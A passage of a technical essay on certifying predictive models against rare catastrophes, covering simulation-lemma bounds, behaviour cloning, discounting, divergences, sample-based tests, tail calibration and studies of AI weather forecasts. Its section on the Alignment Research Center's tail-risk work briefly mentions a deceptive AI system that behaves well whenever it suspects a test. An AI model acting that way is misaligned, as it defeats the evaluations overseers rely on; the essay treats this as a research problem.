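The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, turns a one-step error into a limit on the error in a policy's value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model knows them exactly, and the predicted and true next states are within ε in total variation from every state. The usual form of the lemma is

|V_P − V_Q| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a smaller limit:

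|V_P − V_Q| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

It follows from the growth of total variation. After t steps, the predicted and true distributions of states differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and so do the expected rewards at that step. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all t gives the formula. (If the model can also misjudge each reward by up to r, the numerator of the last fraction becomes 1 − r.)

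Suppose the model misses a 1% chance per step, so that ε is 0.01.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error allowed by the usual lemma | 99 | 9,990 |
| Error allowed by the tight bound | 49.75 | 909 |

The usual proof counts another 1% of the probability as wrong at every step, even after all of it is already wrong. At γ = 0.999, the resulting bound on the error is ten times the highest possible value. The bound works well when the per-step error ε is far below 1 − γ. For example, at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, it is 0.99, while the tight bound is 0.98.

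One simple case reaches the tight bound. A machine earns 1 per step while it works, but at each step it has a 1% chance of breaking down and earning nothing forever after. The model leaves out this chance. The worst error for a given ε is therefore an unmodelled chance of entering a permanent bad state.

A planner who picks the policy with the highest value under the model can lose up to twice the limit. If the model misses a 1% chance, that loss can reach 99.5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99, which leaves almost no guarantee. Keeping the loss to 1% of the highest possible value requires an ε of about one in 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and one in 200,000 at γ = 0.999.

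These figures measure lost reward. The true probability that the machine breaks down within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, while the model's predicted probability is zero. Neither probability depends on the discount factor.

### Guarantees from whole trajectories

Missing a 1% chance of breakdown per step does great damage over 100 steps, but the error is easy to notice in 100-step records because 63% of them contain a breakdown. Longer records can therefore compensate for longer tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for a learner that imitates an expert.

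In behaviour cloning, the learner sees recordings of the expert and chooses the policy with the lowest log loss on the expert's actions. Researchers had long thought that this method scales badly to long tasks. One wrong action can take the learner into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it may keep making mistakes. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of recordings needed under the standard analysis grows with the square of the number of steps.

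Foster and colleagues look at the whole trajectory instead. The total log loss over a recording is the log loss of the learner's distribution over trajectories, so minimising it is maximum likelihood for whole trajectories. If the expert's policy is one of N candidates and there are n recordings, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

H² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of the learner and the expert. The number of steps does not appear. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R · H², where R is the range of the total reward.

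The proof uses the probability that the two policies ever choose different actions during a trajectory. This probability is the same whichever policy is acting, because they pass through the same situations until they first disagree. An error rate on the expert's trajectories, which the learner has seen, therefore also applies to the learner's own trajectories. The shortfall in reward is at most R times the probability of a disagreement, which is at most 4H².

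With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 recordings, the guarantee limits the shortfall to about 1% of R with 99% confidence, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. It depends on several conditions:

- The expert's policy has to be among the candidates.
- R has to stay fixed as the task gets longer. If every step can earn up to 1, R grows with the number of steps, and so does the possible shortfall.
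- The learner has to share its parameters across steps, as language models do. With a separate rule for each step, ln N grows in proportion to the number of steps.
- The expert has to be deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall in general shrinks only with the square root of n, though with a fixed R it still does not depend on the number of steps.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. In language generation, it mostly did not depend on length, though the results were less clear.

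A catastrophe can be represented by setting R to 1 and having the reward lost if the catastrophe happens at any step. The guarantee then limits how much more likely a catastrophe is under the learner than under the expert. With 1,000 candidates and 99% confidence, limiting the difference in probability to one in a million takes about 98 million recordings.

The recordings must also show the behaviour that the developer wants. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who acts at random with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to perform as well as the expert would without this noise. They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H), where H is now the number of steps, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like. With 5% noise, this factor is about 170 for 100 steps and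 2 × 10²² for 1,000 steps. The number of recordings needed can grow this fast when only an unbroken run of correct actions leads to the final situation, because few recordings then show what to do there.

A learner with low log loss on recordings of a noisy expert is close to that expert, but it can still be far from the clean one. It can do much better if it acts for itself and asks the noisy expert what to do in the situations it reaches. The number of rounds needed then grows at most with the square of the number of steps. For a deterministic expert whose noise is limited and spread thinly over many actions, the number of rounds does not grow with the number of steps.

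Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small language model that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token and wrote only noise after its first error. The model reached perfect accuracy with two versions of their method, but learned nothing from over a million interactions when trained on recordings or with two existing interactive methods. In a second test, on school mathematics problems, they made the teacher's sampling so random that it got every problem wrong. Only one version of their method led to any useful learning. The experiments used gradient descent on a loss motivated by the theory, so the proofs do not directly cover them.

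### What a discounted distance leaves out

Discounting limits the effect of distant errors by giving them less weight. The weights can be part of the distance itself. Let TV_t be the total variation between the predicted and true states at step t, and define

d_γ(P, Q) = (1 − γ) · sum over t of γ^t · TV_t

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most d_γ/(1 − γ).

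At γ = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away has 0.00004 times the weight of an event now. Suppose a dam is certain to collapse at step 1,000, ending all further reward, and the model predicts it will stand forever. The discounted distance is 0.00004 and the error in value is 0.004 out of 100, so a developer who accepts a discounted error of 0.1% would accept this model, even though the undiscounted total variation between the two futures is 1.

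The effect of discounting also depends on the length of a step. If each step is a year, 1,000 steps take 1,000 years, but a controller that acts once a second completes them in about 17 minutes. For that controller, the same γ gives almost no weight to an accident later in the same hour.

Nor does discounting always keep the total error finite. Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 per metre. For a fixed policy, Asadi and colleagues limit the error in value to

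γΔ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

with Δ in metres. This requires γK to be below 1. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01 m, the limit is 9 for K = 0.9 and 99 for K = 1. For K = 1.02 there is no finite limit, because the error can grow by 2% per step while its weight shrinks by only 1%.

### When discounting justifies ignoring an error

Some people discount because they care less about later outcomes. At γ = 0.99, a death 1,000 steps from now counts about one 23,000th as much as a death now. Someone who accepts that weighting can reasonably tolerate large errors in predictions that far ahead. But the predictions are still wrong, and the guarantee is useless to anyone who thinks later deaths matter as much as earlier ones.

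The discount factor can also represent a real probability, 1 − γ, that the process ends at each step. The weight γ^t is then the probability that the process is still running at step t. In that case, the unreliable machine's loss of 49.75 out of 100 means it has a 49.75% chance of breaking down before the process ends.

If 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends at each step, discounting justifies ignoring some errors about the far future, because the process will probably end first. But 1 − γ is itself a prediction and can be wrong. If the true chance of ending is 0.1% per step and the developer uses γ = 0.99, the process has a 37% chance of reaching step 1,000, about 8,500 times the weight given to that step. This justification also requires the ending to be harmless. If a project ends because its reactor explodes, rather than because its contract expires, the explosion should count as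 a loss.

Finally, a developer may discount only to keep an infinite sum of rewards finite. This is no reason to ignore late errors, because a developer can avoid an infinite sum without discounting. One option is to use the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, which is at most 1. Another is to set a fixed number of steps and weight them equally. Lobel and Parr prove a similar bound for this case. For the machine with the missed 1% chance, the error over 100 equally weighted steps is 36.6 out of 100.

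### Discounted relative entropy

A planner may suspect that a model will always be slightly wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, define the ambiguity set of such a planner by discounted relative entropy, which is a discounted form of KL divergence. They work in continuous time, but in discrete steps the definition is

discounted KL = sum over t of γ^t · k_t

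where k_t is the average KL divergence at step t.

In the earlier example, the noise was normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the true mean was 0.1 higher than predicted. This error adds 0.005 nats at every step. The discounted total is 0.5 nats with γ = 0.99, while the undiscounted total is infinite.

An ambiguity set with a finite undiscounted radius would therefore exclude this error. The sum of the k_t can be finite only if they shrink towards zero, so the set would contain only distributions that eventually agree with the model. Hansen and colleagues express this in terms of absolute continuity, which requires every event with zero probability under the model to have zero probability under the true distribution. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite future, such as the long-run average of the noise being 0.1. That event has probability 0 under the model and 1 under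 the true distribution, so the shifted mean violates absolute continuity.

Yet a planner should worry about this kind of error, because it is hard to detect. With 100 observations, the best test for telling the two means apart is still wrong 31% of the time. Hansen and colleagues deliberately use discounting to keep such errors in the set.

The drawback is that large errors also add little to the discounted divergence if they start late. If the model is right until step 1,000 and the true mean is 1 from then on, the discounted divergence is only 0.002 nats. A developer who uses the distance as a test would accept that model. A robust planner includes the late error in the ambiguity set, but the error hardly affects the decision if the planner discounts losses at the same rate.

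A planner might try to treat all times equally by letting the discount rate go to zero. Hansen and Sargent (2020) show in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that discounted relative entropy, multiplied by the discount rate, then approaches the long-run average divergence per unit of time, which is 0.005 for the shifted mean. A temporary error has no effect on this average, so a model that is wrong for a million steps and right afterwards scores zero, even if it failed to predict a catastrophe during those steps.

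A limit on the total error also does not restrict when the error occurs. A limit of 0.5 nats allows the mean to be off by 0.1 forever, or a one-in-a-million event to have a 5% chance at the first step. If the error is spread evenly over time, the same limit allows that event a chance of only 0.09% per step.

This is a problem for a planner who wants tomorrow's decisions to agree with today's plan. One remedy from decision theory is to enlarge the set so that the worst case at each step can come from any distribution in it. Hansen and Sargent show that the enlarged set contains almost every distribution that the model does not rule out over a finite time, which makes decisions implausibly cautious. They propose subtracting a penalty proportional to the divergence instead of setting a fixed limit on it.

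### Forecasting the next step and forecasting for ever

So far the model has been fixed, but a predictor that learns from each outcome can improve. Probability theorists distinguish two ways its forecasts can approach the truth. Under strong merging, the total variation distance between the updated forecast and the true distribution of the entire future goes to zero. Weak merging requires this only for the next d steps, for any fixed d.

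Absolute continuity is enough for strong merging, by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem discussed in the section on total variation. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that it is also essentially necessary. A finite total KL divergence guarantees absolute continuity (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026, *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*). Strong merging therefore excludes the same lasting errors as a finite undiscounted radius.

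Laplace's rule for a biased coin achieves only weak merging. After n tosses with k heads, it puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose the true probability of heads is 30%. After 10,000 tosses, the rule's estimate is typically off by about half a percentage point. This error equals the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions for the next toss. For the next ten tosses, the distance is at most ten times as large.

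Total variation over the entire future stays at 1. Laplace's rule is what a Bayesian would use after starting out thinking every possible bias equally likely. After any finite number of tosses, this Bayesian still spreads probability over a continuous range of biases, and so gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly 30%, even though the coin's true bias makes that certain.

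KL divergence shows how far ahead the rule can be trusted. After n tosses, the average divergence for the next toss is about 1/(2n). This goes to zero as n grows, but its sum over all n is infinite. For the next m tosses together, the divergence is roughly ½ · ln(1 + m/n).

| Tosses predicted, after 10,000 observed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.35 nats |
| 1 million | 2.3 nats |

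To keep the same accuracy over a forecast twice as long, the predictor needs twice as much data.

Weak merging is enough for someone who discounts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total variation for the next d steps is at most ε, the error in value is at most

(ε + γ^d)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.1 out of 100. The reason for discounting still determines whether events after step 1,000 can be ignored.

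A low average log loss guarantees less than weak merging does. Leike describes a weaker condition, almost weak merging, in which the predictor can keep making large errors as long as they occur in a vanishing share of steps. This condition holds whenever the total KL divergence grows more slowly than the number of steps. Suppose every outcome is certain, and a predictor gives the true outcome a probability of 100% except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives it only 50%. In the first million steps it makes 19 such errors, and its average log loss is 0.000013 nats. The average would be just as low if those 19 steps were the only ones on which an accident could happen.

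Even strong merging can come too late to prevent a disaster. Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) proves strong merging for a predictor that always uses whichever theory on its list gives the shortest combined description of theory and data, provided that the true theory is on the list. He also gives an example of how long this can take. Suppose the simplest theory is that a pump will run forever, but it will actually run for n days and then stop for good. Forecasts of the next day are wrong once, forecasts of the next ten days are wrong ten times, and forecasts of the whole future are wrong every day until the pump stops, where n can be as large as we like.

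A Bayesian who considers both theories has the same difficulty. If they initially give the second theory a probability of 0.1%, that probability won't change until the pump stops, because the two theories fit all the earlier data equally well.

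## What finite data can certify

The guarantees so far assume a known limit on some distance between P and Q. A developer can compute or simulate the model's distribution Q, but knows the true distribution P only through a finite number of observed outcomes. Whether those outcomes can establish the limit depends on which distance is used.

### How fast the estimates improve

The simplest estimate of the distance between the true distribution and the model is the distance between the observed sample and the model. This works well for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the kernel never exceeds 1, the squared MMD between P and a sample of n outcomes drawn from it averages at most 1/n, so 10,000 outcomes give an error in MMD of about 0.01. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that this rate does not depend on the number of dimensions. Wasserstein distance is much harder to estimate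 when each outcome consists of many quantities.

| Distance | Error from n outcomes | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with a bounded kernel | About 1/√n | 4 times |
| Kolmogorov, one quantity | About 1/√n | 4 times |
| Wasserstein, one quantity in a bounded range | About 1/√n | 4 times |
| Wasserstein, 10 quantities in a bounded region | About n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
| Total variation, continuous outcomes | No useful upper limit without assumptions | No amount is enough |
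| Likelihood-ratio bound | No upper limit without assumptions | No amount is enough |

The simple estimate of total variation, the distance between the sample and the model, is always 1 for a continuous model, however good the model is, because the sample consists of n separate points and the model gives each of them zero probability. Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that more sophisticated methods also fail. Suppose a method uses samples from two distributions to compute an upper limit on the total variation between them, and this limit is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distributions are. If the distributions are continuous, the method must return the useless limit of 1 at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical.

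Knowing Q exactly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model is perfect in one world, where outcomes are drawn from Q. In a second world, someone drew a billion points from Q in advance, and every outcome is one of those points, picked at random. The total variation between the second world's distribution and the model's is 1. But 1,000 outcomes from the second world look just like 1,000 outcomes from Q unless some point comes up twice, which has a chance of about one in 2,000. A method that certified the model in the first world would therefore also certify it in the second, where it is wrong.

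An engineer can reasonably dismiss that world as absurd, but doing so assumes something about P. One common assumption is that only K outcomes are possible. Hore and Barber report that if both distributions are known only from samples, estimating total variation takes well over K/log K samples, and even telling identical distributions from clearly different ones takes on the order of K^(2/3). For five-word sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000, K^(2/3) is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

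Hore and Barber's solution is to add the same random noise to both distributions before comparing them. They call the resulting distance blurred total variation, and construct upper and lower limits for it that need no assumptions about P or Q. In the earlier dam example, where the true levels fell halfway between the predicted ones, blurring with a standard deviation of 10 mm reduces total variation from 1 to 0.0005. The guarantee covers every event defined by a noisy reading of the water level, but not events that depend on the exact level. The limits can still be loose when outcomes have many dimensions, unless the data lie in a low-dimensional space.

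Lower bounds on total variation are easy to get. If an event's observed frequency differs from its predicted probability, the distance is at least as large as that difference, allowing for sampling error. Finite data can prove that a model is bad by this measure but not that it is good.

Likelihood-ratio bounds have the same asymmetry. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of one in a trillion and the true probability is one in a billion. The ratio is 1,000, but a million trials will almost certainly not include the event. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (2018) uses this idea to prove that no finite number of samples can verify pure differential privacy, which bounds a likelihood ratio, unless the tester makes assumptions about the system. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a software library for privacy tests, treats a failed test as evidence of a violation but does not treat a passed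 test as evidence of privacy. Finite data also cannot set an upper limit on KL divergence without assumptions, because the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a possible event, even one that never appears in the sample.

The distances that are easy to estimate are also the least sensitive to rare catastrophes. With 10,000 outcomes, the estimation error in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is about 0.01, while an unpredicted catastrophe with a probability of one in a thousand changes the MMD with a Gaussian kernel by at most 0.0014.

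### What a measured log loss shows

A measured log loss includes both the KL divergence and the unknown entropy of P, so the divergence cannot be calculated from the loss alone. But when two models are scored on the same outcomes, the entropy cancels, and the difference in their log losses equals the difference in their KL divergences. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30%, and two models always predict 20% and 25%. Their log losses are 0.639 and 0.617, so the second model is better by 0.022 nats. The first model's KL divergence is therefore at least 0.022 nats, because the second model's cannot be negative.

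The second model's KL divergence is 0.006 nats, but the scores are equally consistent with any value from 0 to 0.617. A model can rank first in every comparison and still be far from the true distribution. A developer can calculate the KL divergence directly in a simulation or a game with known odds.

### The rule of three

If the worry is one named catastrophe, counting is simpler than estimating a distance. Suppose the catastrophe has probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is

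(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

If each trial independently has probability p of a catastrophe, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n or more, this is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. So n trials without a catastrophe rule out any rate above 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. To certify a rate of at most one in a million at that confidence, a developer needs about three million trials without a catastrophe.

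The table applies the rule to the model from the first section that predicted a rate of one in a million when the true rate was one in a thousand.

| Trials | Chance of a clean run at the true rate | Chance of a clean run at the predicted rate | Limit after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 99.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% | 3 in 10,000 |
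| 3 million | Practically zero | 5% | 1 in a million |

Exposing the error takes about a thousandth as many trials as confirming the prediction would have. If the true rate is one in a thousand, three thousand trials have a 95% chance of producing a catastrophe that the model predicted was almost impossible. The last row also shows that a system with a true rate of exactly one in a million would usually fail the test for certifying that rate. To have a 95% chance of completing three million trials without a catastrophe, its rate would have to be about one in 58 million.

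The guarantee covers one action or policy. If an optimiser can choose among 1,000 policies and the developer wants 95% confidence that all 1,000 limits hold, each policy needs about 9.9 million clean trials, or nearly 10 billion in total.

Dependent trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If three million journeys took place over 3,000 days, and a crash depends mainly on the day's weather, the journeys may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful for a system that can detect when it is being tested.

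### Scoring the whole forecast

Counting ignores most of what a trial shows. A flood that stops just below the top of the dam counts as a clean trial, although it says something about the tail. Proper scoring rules such as log loss, which reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, use the full outcome. Another proper rule, the continuous ranked probability score, looks at every threshold x. It takes the predicted probability that the outcome is at most x, subtracts 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, and adds up the squares. The expected penalty for a wrong forecast is then

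sum over x of (Q(at most x) − P(at most x))²

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes.

With enough data, all proper rules favour the true distribution, but *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* points out that they can rank imperfect models differently on a finite sample. They also share a weakness, which is that missing a rare, heavy tail can barely change the score. In the earlier hidden-tail example, a model predicted exponential losses, but one loss in a thousand came from a much heavier distribution. A perfect forecast would have an expected score of about 0.5, and missing the heavy tail worsens it by 0.000000026.

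The theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb, discussed in the section on KL divergence, shows that every proper rule has this weakness. Mixing a small amount of a heavier-tailed distribution into a forecast changes the expected score only slightly, but it immediately gives the forecast the heavier tail, so the expected score cannot track the change in the tail.

Asking forecasters for the tail exponent directly does not work either. Suppose some scoring rule always gave the correct exponent the best expected score, and consider mixtures of a distribution with exponent 3 and one with exponent 2. Reporting 3 must score better when the first distribution has all the weight, and reporting 2 must score better when the second does. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with the weights, so the two reports tie at some mixture in between. But every such mixture has exponent 2, so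 reporting 2 should score better there. Brehmer and Strokorb conclude that no such scoring rule exists. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* adds that using several scoring rules together does not solve the problem.

Scores can still assess a tail up to a fixed level. For the 99% quantile, the level that 1% of losses exceed, a suitable score penalizes the forecast by 0.99 for each unit by which the loss exceeds it and by 0.01 for each unit by which the loss falls short. CVaR can't be scored this way on its own, but *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes scores that assess it jointly with the matching quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that this may be enough in practice, since users often care more about a high quantile than about the tail's ultimate shape. The level still has to suit the amount of data. Among 10,000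 losses, about 100 exceed the 99% quantile, but there is only a 1% chance that any exceeds the one-in-a-million level.

### Judging forecasts only by disasters

People often focus on extremes by asking, after a disaster, who predicted it. This rewards the wrong forecasters. If floods occur on 1% of days, a forecaster who says 99% every day will look better after a flood than one who says 1% every day.

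| | Average log loss on days with a flood | Average log loss on all days |
|---|---|---|
| Says 1% | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| Says 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 |

A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of floods looks far better when scored only on the days when floods occurred. Sebastian Lerch and co-authors named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. A developer can avoid it by selecting cases by forecast instead of outcome, for example by checking every day on which the predicted chance of a flood was above 10%.

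*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* proposes two checks for outcomes above a high threshold t. The first checks occurrence by dividing the share of outcomes above t by the average predicted probability of exceeding t. This ratio should approach 1 as t rises. The alarmist fails because its ratio is about 0.01. A model whose tail has the right shape but probabilities a thousand times too small also fails.

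The second check, for severity, uses each outcome above t. The developer computes the model's probability of an excess no larger than the one that occurred, given that there was an excess. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of them are close to 1, the model's predicted excesses are too small.

Severity matters because a forecast can give the right probability of extreme outcomes on average and still be useless on the days they occur. In one example, the typical size of the outcome varies from day to day, and the forecaster's estimate of it has the same distribution but is independent of the true value. Averaged over all days, the forecaster gives the correct probability of exceeding every threshold. But extreme outcomes come mostly from days when the typical size is large, and the forecaster does not know which days those are, so it badly underestimates how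 far outcomes exceed the threshold.

Tail calibration is a partial remedy because it is defined in the limit as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome, where data run out. A developer can check only thresholds that enough outcomes have exceeded, and then has to assume that the pattern continues above them.

### Estimating risks too rare to observe

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for it. Suppose a simulator draws river levels from a normal distribution, and the dam overflows at 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of one in a million. Instead of sampling from Q, the developer samples from another distribution R, centred on the overflow level, and gives each sample x a weight of Q(x)/R(x). The average weight, counting samples without an overflow as zero, estimates Q(A):

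Q(A) = E_R[Q/R if A happens, otherwise 0]

With 1,000 samples, the typical error is about 7% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 200 million samples to do as well.

The method assumes that the developer can compute Q/R and that R covers every way the catastrophe can happen. If the dam fails as often at extremely low river levels as at high ones, samples centred on high levels will almost never include the low-level failures, and the estimate will be half what it should be. The probability being estimated is the one under Q, the simulator's distribution, so the method can't detect errors in the simulator.

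Extreme-value extrapolation starts from real observations. It assumes that the largest of n losses, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows. Under this assumption, losses above a high threshold t follow a simple formula:

P(L > t + x, given L > t) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

The analyst estimates the scale σ and the shape γ from the largest losses and then extrapolates. When γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).

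Suppose 100 of 10,000 losses exceed t, σ is 1, and the catastrophe is a loss above t + 10. The estimate of γ from those 100 losses has a standard error of about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.1 would be compatible with a true γ of either 0 or 0.2. The catastrophe has a probability of about 0.5 in a million if γ is 0, and about 41 in a million if γ is 0.2.

The method also assumes that the unseen extremes have the same causes as the largest observed losses. This is plausible for floods, where a record flood is a larger version of an ordinary one. It is less plausible for the delivery drone, because records of late parcels say little about crashes. (The next section reports how well extrapolation has worked on language models.)

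The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the risk of a failure without first observing one. The setup consists of an AI system that suggests actions, a second program that detects catastrophic ones, and a distribution of inputs. Searching for inputs that trigger the detector may fail if they are extremely rare, or if a deceptive system behaves well whenever it suspects a test. But such a system may occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, and researchers might be able to estimate the chance of that mistake from the system's internal structure, even if no test triggers it.

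Suppose the detector responds only when 20 features of the network's internal state are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that the detector responds is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. One version of the method estimates such probabilities by approximating the activations at each layer with a normal distribution, computing each layer's mean and covariance from those of the previous layer.

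The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 20 features always occur together, the probability is 1%. The group gives an example in which one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers agree. The two answers always agree, but a layer-by-layer estimate treats them as separate coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

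KL divergence is also a problem for another version of the method, which chooses features for each layer by minimising it and so may ignore a feature that matters only in catastrophes. The group considers finding a better measure a major open problem. It also acknowledges that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, that it has no catastrophe detector with the properties it needs, and that the test inputs may differ from those in real use. In the group's experiments up to then, the approach had not beaten importance sampling. The group hopes for estimates good enough to show that a system sometimes chooses to cause harm, which requires much less precision.

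### Certifying a simulator

Other methods certify the size of a simulator's ordinary errors but do not cover rare events. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) treats the simulator as a black box and examines how its error varies across scenarios, such as the questions in a survey.

For each scenario, the real data leave a range of plausible true values, and the method takes the largest discrepancy between the simulator and any value in that range. It then sets an error limit for 90% of scenarios slightly above the 90th percentile of these worst-case discrepancies, to allow for ranges that miss the true value. The method guarantees that a new scenario's error will be below this limit with probability at least 90% minus a correction that shrinks as the number of scenarios grows.

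Lin and colleagues tested how well four language models simulate human answers to 235 questions from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared 200 simulated answers with up to 500 human ones and measured the squared difference between the averages. GPT-4o had the most stable errors. All four models did better than random answers on over 80% of the questions, but made serious errors on the hardest ones.

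With 235 questions, the correction is about 10.5 percentage points, so even the top of the curve covers only about 89.5% of new questions. Most of that shortfall comes from the method's general-purpose bounds. If the errors were known exactly, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1.3% on the share of new questions with an error larger than the largest of the 235. Neither figure could rule out the simulator failing completely in one case in a thousand. The guarantee also requires new scenarios to come from the same population as the old ones, and it does not yet cover systems that change over time.

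*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* bounds a model's error about the average next state, as mentioned in the section on Wasserstein distance. The method covers the possible states with a fine grid, runs a noisy simulator many times from each grid point with each control input, and compares the results with the model's predictions. Away from the grid points, it assumes that the error changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance from them. It also assumes a known upper limit on the variance of the noise. In the experiments, both limits were estimated from data.

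In 1,000 simulated runs of a small wheeled robot, an earlier method that ignored the noise led to 44 collisions, while a controller that allowed for the new gap had none. By the rule of three, this limits the controller's collision rate from that starting point to about 0.3%. The formal guarantee is weaker. With 95.95% confidence, it ensures only that the average path reaches the target without a collision. The paper presents this confidence as covering all states and inputs at once, but the proof calculates the chance of a sampling error for each state and input separately and does not add these chances up over the grid. The "real" system was also another simulator, so the gap between it and an actual robot remains unmeasured.

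## What tests of real predictive systems show

A model can have a good average score and still be badly wrong about rare or unfamiliar cases. Researchers have looked for this pattern in models that forecast weather, generate driving videos, simulate robots and answer questions. These studies compare an overall score with the errors on selected cases. None measures the distance between the true distribution P and the predicted distribution Q directly, because P is unknown. Few of the selected cases are catastrophes. The weather studies include heatwaves and storms, some of which kill people, but the other studies mostly concern failures such as a misplaced block or an invented fact.

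### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a leading European forecasting model. HRES solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while the AI models learn patterns from past weather. The researchers identified the heat, cold and wind records set from 1979 to 2017 for each place and calendar month, then selected every observation from 2018 and 2020 that broke one. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 record-breaking observations for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

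Forecasts were scored by root-mean-square error. Over the whole of 2020, all the AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly every lead time, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES beat every AI model at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in forecasts a few days ahead or less.

Heat records barely affect the overall score because only about one in 1,100 temperatures was a heat record. Suppose a model's error is 2°C overall and 5°C on heat records. Forecasting every heat record perfectly would only reduce its overall error to 1.994°C.

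The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Their forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A forecast with a hard cap at the old record would be 5°C too low when the weather broke a heat record by 5°C, as it did in some parts of north-western America in 2021. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and for heat and wind records it grew much less than the AI models' errors did.

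To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both forecast a record, and HRES still did better. The AI models forecast too few records in total.

Part of the gap may arise because the AI models are trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. That average is usually too mild on a day that ends in a record. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather. But averaging should matter least at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain, and the gap was largest at those lead times.

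Newer AI models forecast a range of outcomes and may do better. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, calls the tested models an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Zhang and colleagues expect similar difficulties in the newer models because these learn from the same historical data. Developers train the newer models with proper scoring rules, which can penalize a forecast only slightly for leaving out the tail.

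Some unprecedented events are predictable from past data. GraphCast forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. Another AI model, FourCastNet, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. The three tested models tended to make errors on the same records, so agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than it seems.

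### Driving videos that look right

Developers of video models often report the Fréchet video distance, which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A neural network converts each clip into a list of numerical features, and the developer fits a normal distribution to the features of each set. If the fitted means are m₁ and m₂ and the covariance matrices are C₁ and C₂, the distance is

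|m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two normal distributions. For a single feature with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

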